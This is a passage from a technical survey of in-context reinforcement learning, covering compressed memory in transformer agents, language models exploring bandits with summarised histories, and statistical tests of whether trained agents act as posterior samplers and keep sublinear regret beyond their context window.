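This result shows that the latent tokens can preserve information, but the test is fairly easy. The first compression happens after exactly 50 pulls, so the compressor reads all the evidence from before the delay at once. Later compressions mainly have to preserve that evidence. The observations also mark which transitions belong to the delay, so the model doesn't have to infer which ones to ignore. With a 200-step delay, a run involves six compressions, compared with three in training. A run of 50,000 pulls would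 involve over 1,000, and small errors could build up.

The other tests compare RAD with AD models that have longer contexts:

| Task | AD context, tokens | RAD context, tokens | RAD computation per action, relative to AD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 19% | RAD earned more |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 42% | RAD earned more |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 7% | RAD generally did as well or better |

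In Dark Room, RAD also outperformed DPT. DPT earned more reward than RAD in Dark Key-to-Door, but it had been trained on optimal actions, which designers often don't know. The clearest evidence that the memory works comes from Dark Room, where RAD earned more reward than AD even though RAD's recent transitions covered little more than one 20-step episode and AD's context held four episodes.

RAD has no regret theorem. Lin and colleagues' guarantee would apply only if the latent tokens and recent transitions together contained nearly all the information that the source algorithm uses, and the training procedure does not ensure this. Ma and colleagues justify AD by its average over the posterior, but compressed tokens preserve that average only if they preserve the relevant evidence. Ma and colleagues also name unstable training as a key limitation.

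### Continuous and discrete memory

Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, prove that a transformer with a small memory can carry out a complete learning algorithm. Their first example is weighted majority. In each round, several experts predict a bit, the learner makes its own prediction, and then the correct answer appears. The algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by e^η whenever the expert is right, so the logarithm of the weight is

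λ_i = η × (number of correct predictions by expert i).

The construction stores all these logarithms in a single latent token. Each expert has its own direction in the token, at right angles to the others, and λ_i is the token's coordinate in that direction. Updating the memory only requires addition. To make a prediction, the model uses attention, which already exponentiates its scores and takes a weighted average:

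probability of predicting 1 = Σ_{i predicts 1} e^(λ_i) / Σ_i e^(λ_i).

For example, suppose η = 0.5 and four experts have been right 9, 6, 5 and 4 times. Their weights are about 90, 20, 12 and 7, so the first expert has 69% of the vote.

A two-layer network reproduces the algorithm exactly if its attention is perfectly sharp. Otherwise, it can approximate the algorithm to any desired accuracy over a fixed number of rounds. The network therefore has the same regret bound as weighted majority, of order √(T ln n) for n experts when η is tuned to the run length T. This guarantee holds with a fixed-size memory but requires full feedback.

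Anand and colleagues give a similar construction for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Their network stores these estimates in one latent token per action. They prove that the network updates the estimates correctly for any sequence of actions, but the theorem doesn't specify how the agent should explore, so it gives no regret bound.

They also trained small transformers on the expert problem without specifying what the memory should contain. One type carried a continuous latent token from round to round, and the other carried discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 311. Training runs had up to 200 rounds and four experts. The table gives the regret after 1,000 rounds against the best single expert. This regret can be negative because combining the experts can work better than following any one of them.

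| What the learner carries between rounds | Bits | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority vote) | 0 | 144 |
| 1 to 16 discrete tokens, trained | 8 to 132 | 141 to 148 |
| Hand-designed record of the experts' errors | 8 | 14.6 |
| Hand-designed record of the experts' errors | 12 | 4.8 |
| Continuous token, trained, then rounded | 80 | −20.5 |
| Continuous token, trained, full precision | 2,048 | −21.1 |

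The discrete models never did noticeably better than majority vote. Two discrete tokens have more than enough capacity for the 12-bit record, but the models didn't learn to use them. The continuous models did learn to use their memory, and Anand and colleagues could read each expert's number of errors from the latent token almost perfectly. How the model updated its memory also mattered. When it replaced the token in every round instead of adding to it, one training run ended with a regret of 16 and another with 138.

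The guarantee for the hand-built network doesn't carry over to the trained ones, which can learn the right algorithm on their training distribution and still lack its worst-case guarantee. In another experiment, Anand and colleagues generated data for which weighted majority is the best possible predictor, and one trained model reproduced that algorithm's predictions almost exactly. They then let an adversary choose each answer after seeing the model's prediction. The model's regret, now measured by the logarithmic loss of the predicted probabilities, reached 47 within 500 rounds, while the regret of weighted majority can never exceed ln 4, or about 1.4.

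### Summaries for language models

For language models, the program can write the summary as text. The prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026) lists how often the agent has pressed each of five buttons and the average reward from each. When rewards are 0 or 1, these counts and averages are a sufficient statistic, apart from rounding. If the averages have two decimal places, the model can recover the exact number of 1s from a button for up to 100 presses.

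Summaries often help even when the full history easily fits in the context window. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit where one arm won 60% of the time and the other four each won 40%. Only one combination of model and prompt explored well: GPT-4 with a summarised history, a hint to explore and an instruction to reason step by step. It was run 40 times for 200 pulls each, and in 3% of runs it never chose the best arm in the last 100 pulls. With the raw history and otherwise the same prompt, the figure was 12%.

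The summary was a sufficient statistic, so it gave GPT-4 the evidence it needed, but it wasn't enough by itself to make the model explore. Without the hint and the reasoning, GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average so far 99% of the time, and in six of ten runs it never chose the best arm in the second half.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on 16 bandit tasks. The scores below are win rates, the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which a model earned significantly more reward. "UCB values" means the prompt included UCB's estimated reward and exploration bonus for each arm.

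| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| UCB values | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

UCB itself scored 90.6. To match it, a model with the UCB values in its prompt only had to add two numbers for each arm and choose the largest total, but none of the models did this reliably. In the tasks with 0/1 rewards, Gemini 1.5 Flash with summaries had chosen the best arm in 9.3% of pulls after 100 steps and 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 33% to 65%. Flash's average regret per step therefore hardly fell, so its total regret grew almost linearly over the run.

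Fine-tuning reversed the advantage of summaries. When Nie and colleagues trained Flash to imitate UCB, its win rate was 65.6 with raw histories but only 28.3 with condensed ones. (The text describes the condensed histories as summaries, while the results table lists them as UCB values.) Nie and colleagues suggest that raw histories contain richer information. But UCB's next action depends only on the pull counts, average rewards and step count, so a raw history can't contain more information about that action than a summary of these. The difference more likely comes from how the model learned or generalised.

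Nie and colleagues also call a text summary sufficient if, in the limit of long runs, the best agent that reads it has the same average regret per step as the best agent that reads the raw history. This condition is much weaker than preserving the posterior. By Cover's result on agents that know the time, a summary containing only the step count and the last two pulls would qualify in a two-armed bandit. Total regret could still grow much faster than √T, so a summary that is sufficient in this sense may not preserve a regret guarantee.

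Newer results also favour summaries for models without fine-tuning. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the names of the arms can suggest which one is best, sometimes wrongly. When numbered names were misleading, Qwen3-32B tried one arm over nine turns with the full history, but 1.7 arms on average with a summary. Nine turns fit in any context window, so the summary must have helped for some reason other than saving space.

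Summaries are harder to write when rewards depend on a changing context, such as which user is asking for a film recommendation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that with many arms or contexts, the agent may try each combination only a few times, so separate averages are hardly shorter than the full record. If rewards are linear in the features, X and y still give an exact summary, but Nie and colleagues didn't test it because they considered it much less interpretable for a language model. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the UCB values for the current user instead of the raw history raised its win rate from 7.1 to 64.3.

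*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) used a history of 4,000 rounds, which exceeded the context window of every model in the study. The prompt therefore presented selected or averaged rounds as if they were the entire history. Selection and averaging can discard evidence, so the posterior may change. The test also showed the reward of every arm in every past round and asked only for the best current choice, so it didn't measure exploration.

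A language model can also write the summary itself. Anand and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on their expert problem for 100 rounds. With only the conversation history, it did about as well as majority vote or following the experts who had been right in the previous round. When it could also write a short note after each round and read it in the next, its regret fell significantly. The model usually recorded how often each expert had been right, which is what weighted majority needs. The full history remained in the context in both cases, so the experiment shows that notes help the model use its history, but not that they can replace it.

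None of these prompting methods has a regret theorem, even when the summary is exact, because nobody has shown that the model chooses actions as posterior sampling or UCB would. Fine-tuning on UCB's choices is a form of AD, so Lin and colleagues' Theorem 6 applies to it in principle. But Nie and colleagues generated only 50 UCB histories for each bandit setting they trained on, and with so few, the theorem's bound on the imitation error is far larger than the maximum possible regret.

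## Testing an agent against the guarantee

Lee and colleagues' regret bounds apply to a trained DPT model only under Assumption 1, under which the model's action probabilities exactly match those of a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. Their tests use only the model's predictions, so anyone who can run an agent on chosen inputs can repeat the tests.

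### Two properties of every posterior sampler

Chen and colleagues define a model M as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks and some fixed rule K satisfy

M(a | D) = Σ_τ K(a | τ) P(τ | D)

for every action a and dataset D. In Thompson sampling, K(a | τ) is 1 for the optimal action in task τ and 0 for the others. Theorem 1 requires the prior to be the pretraining distribution, but this definition accepts any prior. If a model fails the definition, it therefore can't be a posterior sampler that has merely learned a different prior.

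The right-hand side depends on the data only through the posterior, so two datasets with the same sufficient statistic must give the same action probabilities. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards of known variance, the statistic is the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm, so rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 from an arm must have the same effect as 0.1 and 0.9.

The action probabilities must also form a martingale, which means that if the model simulates its own future actions and rewards, the average of its later action probabilities must equal its current ones. In the two-bandit example with n = 1, posterior sampling pulls the left arm with probability 0.6. The next pull's outcome favours task 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which raises the probability of pulling left to 0.692. Otherwise, the probability of pulling left falls to 0.5. The average is 0.52 × 0.692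 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the current probability.

A perfect copy of UCB would fail the martingale condition. With two arms, UCB pulls each once, so after the first pull it chooses the other arm with probability 1, but it may not choose that arm again on the pull after that. The condition therefore suits DPT, and it suits AD models that imitate Thompson sampling, but not AD in general.

### How the tests work

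DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants with an extra output that predicts rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories from Thompson sampling, so it doesn't need optimal actions as labels.

The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits had five arms and contexts of up to 500 transitions. The linear bandits had ten arms, each described by two numbers, and contexts of up to 200 transitions. These limits match the pretraining lengths, and the model could always read the whole context, so a failure cannot be due to truncation or untrained positions.

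To test the sufficient-statistic condition, Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 tasks with one context each and changed each context in a way that preserved the statistic. They either sorted the transitions from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with different values that had the same total. (The second method doesn't work for rewards of 0 or 1.) If d̄ is the average change in the action probabilities and C is the covariance matrix of the changes, the test statistic is

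5,000 × d̄ᵀ C⁻¹ d̄.

This is the paired Hotelling test, a version of the paired t-test for several quantities at once. It leaves out one action because the changes across all actions always add up to zero. A small p-value means that an average change this large would be very unlikely if the true average were zero.

For the martingale condition, they took one starting context for each setting and had the model simulate 5,000 futures of 50 to 450 pulls. They then used the same test to compare the action probabilities before and after the simulated pulls.

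### Results by context length

The table gives p-values for DPT with contexts the model collected itself. Chen and colleagues rejected a condition when the p-value was below 0.05.

| Context length | Gaussian, sorted | Gaussian, replaced | Bernoulli, sorted | Linear, sorted | Linear, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | – | – | – | 4 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁹ | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
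| 100 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵ | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹³³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 150 | – | – | – | 8 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 7 × 10⁻³³ |
| 200 | 1 × 10⁻²⁸² | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸² | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 300 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵⁶ | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | – | – |
| 400 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁹ | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷ | – | – |
| 500 | 6 × 10⁻²²⁴ | < 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁷ | – | – |

DPT also failed every test on contexts from other policies, where the largest p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁷. The variants DPT′ and GDPT failed every sufficient-statistic test. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. GDPT's two passes were in Bernoulli bandits, with starting contexts of 50 and 100 pulls and p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. In the same setting, its p-values were all below 10⁻²³ for starting contexts of 200 or more pulls.

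In Gaussian bandits, GDPT nevertheless had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. When given a fixed context, DPT′ chose nearly as well as Thompson sampling. Low regret is therefore not evidence that a model satisfies Assumption 1, because the model may differ from Thompson sampling mainly in how it chooses between almost equally good arms.

Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures. Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of the context by omitting position encodings and averaging over all transitions before the output. Sorting the context then had no effect, but both models still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. The models probably failed the reward-replacement tests because the network transforms each reward before averaging. Unless that transformation is linear, the average depends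 on the rewards' spread as well as their total.

### How much a failed test means

A p-value doesn't measure how far the action probabilities moved, although the smallest exact value in the table's first column of results, 1 × 10⁻²⁸², and the largest in the last column, 2 × 10⁻⁴, both lead to rejection. With 5,000 tasks, the Gaussian result for sorted contexts of length 50 corresponds to an average shift of about half the shift's standard deviation across tasks. The average could be 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002, or 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The test can also miss violations that cancel out, such as a rise of 0.1 in half the tasks and a fall of 0.1 in the other half.

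The altered contexts are also unlike those that arise in practice. A real run almost never produces rewards in ascending order. In the Gaussian bandits, the replacement rewards have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, compared with 0.3 for real ones. Assumption 1 covers every dataset, so these failures refute it, but they are weaker evidence about how the model behaves on ordinary data.

Another problem with the martingale results for DPT′ is that its reward labels come from the optimal action. Suppose an agent knows that one arm wins half the time, while the other's win rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling chooses the uncertain arm with probability 0.5. A perfectly trained DPT′ would do the same, but it would simulate that arm's reward as if the arm were the better one, so the simulated win probability would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. After one simulated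 pull, its average probability of choosing the uncertain arm would be 0.56, up from 0.5. Even a perfect DPT′ can therefore fail the test. GDPT is a fairer test case because it learns from the rewards that Thompson sampling received.

Long simulations can also turn small errors into large ones. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property in language models that predicted sequences of 0s and 1s. After 50 observations, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor for 25 simulated steps, but more left it over 100 steps. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Someone testing an agent should therefore include short simulations and run an exact posterior sampler through the same procedure for comparison.

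Reporting a distance alongside the p-value also helps. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction but may worsen predictions very little. After 256 observations of 0s and 1s, the lightly smoothed predictions of the language model Qwen2.5-14B had a KL divergence of only 0.011 bits from the exact Bayesian ones. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes transformers that reproduce known posteriors in controlled prediction tasks, so a transformer need not fail the test.

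Even a small distance doesn't restore the regret guarantee. If an agent's action probabilities had an average error of 0.011 bits, or about 0.0076 nats, Lin and colleagues' Theorem 6 would give no useful bound for runs of more than about 11 steps, ignoring constants. The agent might still perform very well, but showing that would require measuring its regret.

### Changing only the old evidence

Chen and colleagues change the record without changing the evidence, and a posterior sampler must not react. A test for truncation can do the reverse, changing only evidence that is older than the window and checking that the agent does react. This is a proposal rather than an established test, but it follows directly from the definition of the posterior:

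1. Generate a window W of w transitions by random play.
2. Generate two older records, U and U′, that favour different actions.
3. Calculate what posterior sampling would do after U followed by W, and after U′ followed by W.
4. Feed both histories to the agent one transition at a time, so that any memory it has can update, and compare its action probabilities with the calculated ones.

In the two-bandit example with w = 100, suppose W contains 50 pulls that favour task 1 and 50 that favour task 2. If U has 30 pulls for task 1 and 20 for task 2, posterior sampling pulls left with probability 0.983. With those counts reversed in U′, the probability is 0.017. An agent that treats the last 100 pulls as its whole record pulls left with probability 0.5 in both cases. To pass, an agent's probability has to change by about 0.97 between U and U′.

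The test's outcome is certain for a transformer that receives only the last w transitions, because its two inputs are identical. The test is more useful when it is unclear how far back an agent can use evidence, as with a learned memory, stacked attention windows or an undocumented rule for dropping data. Moving the changed evidence further back until the agent stops reacting to it gives the agent's effective window. Ma and colleagues' Delayed-Bandit test uses a similar principle.

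In a test of whether an agent can recall information from beyond its context window, all the evidence that matters has to be older than the window. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) shows how a mixed test can hide a failure. The agent had to recall a cue from the start of a corridor. When the distance back to the cue varied between 7 and 22 steps, the agent did well with a context of either 14 or 22 steps. When the distance was always 22 steps, the agent with the 14-step context failed.

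The test also needs a control in which the change occurs inside the window, because an agent may fail to use evidence in its context. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In one difficult setting, an AD model scored −7.9 with a context of 500 transitions and −8.8 with 2,000, so the additional history did not help.

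*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) gives a measured example of lost evidence in models that predict an environment's responses. The models had a 128-step window, and the tests went four times beyond it. On the paper's measure of how much the context helps, the raw history scored 0.03 to 0.06. Compressing the history whenever the window filled raised the score to between 0.44 and 0.54.

### Measuring the slope of regret

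A second proposed check looks at regret over a run many times longer than the window. If regret is proportional to t^b after t steps, plotting both on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope b. Regret of order √T has a slope of one half, slower growth has a lower slope, and linear regret has a slope of one. Between steps t₁ and t₂, the slope is

ln(R(t₂)/R(t₁)) / ln(t₂/t₁),

where R(t) is the regret after t steps, averaged over many tasks.

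Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, fitted such slopes to language models in online learning with full feedback. Over 500 rounds of randomly generated losses, GPT-4o with a summarised history had a slope of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a standard algorithm with a sublinear regret guarantee. On two harder types of loss sequence, they couldn't rule out linear regret for GPT-4. Their runs were not designed to test truncation, which requires choosing the run length relative to the context window.

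The two-bandit example shows why. The table compares an agent that reads only the last 100 pulls with one that reads all of them. Each slope covers the interval since the previous row.

| Pulls | Run divided by window | Regret, window of 100 | Slope | Regret, full history | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.85 | – | 0.85 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.57 | 3.16 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.03 | 0.46 | 3.44 | 0.04 |
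| 10,000 | 100 | 67.7 | 0.87 | 3.44 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 654 | 0.99 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

For the first 100 pulls, both agents read the same record and act with the same probabilities, so measuring regret over this period cannot distinguish them, however many times the tester repeats it. The run in Lee and colleagues' five-armed bandit test was no longer than the window, so its low regret provides no evidence about regret after truncation begins.

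Even a run ten times as long as the window can be misleading. The slope from 100 to 1,000 pulls is 0.46, which looks like √T regret, because regret from early learning still makes up a third of the total. The average loss per pull shows the problem earlier. It is 0.0065 both between pulls 101 and 1,000 and between pulls 1,001 and 10,000, whereas with √T regret it would have fallen by a factor of about 3.2.

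*Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (Gupta, Tavker and colleagues, 2026) compared bandit agents that read the full history with agents that read about 2,000 recent interactions. Over runs of up to 10,000 rounds, the shorter history caused only minor losses on some datasets. This is evidence about runs up to about five times the window length, but it can't establish how regret grows over much longer ones.

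Park and colleagues also use a trend test, which counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next. This test would be misleading here because, with a window of 100, the agent rarely pulls the wrong arm. If the tester counts a loss only for wrong pulls, the average falls after nearly every correct one, so the test would show a decreasing trend even though regret is linear. The usual p-value for a line fitted to a single regret curve is also unreliable, because each point includes all the earlier losses and the points therefore aren't independent. Repeating the whole run on many tasks gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

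The test should also include tasks hard enough that w transitions leave real doubt about the best action. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with a window of 1,000 makes too few mistakes for any practical run to reveal the linear growth. With rates of 0.51 and 0.49, the same window gives an error rate of about 35%.

A poor result on a long run can have causes other than truncation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents on a version of Dark Room with safety costs, the first pretrained on 300-step contexts and the second on 1,500-step contexts. In testing, both had a 1,500-step window, enough for all 50 episodes. The first agent was ahead in episode 10, with a return of 0.834 against 0.751, but by episode 50 it had fallen to 0.532 while the second had reached 0.980. No evidence had left the window, so the first agent's decline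 was due to its short pretraining contexts.
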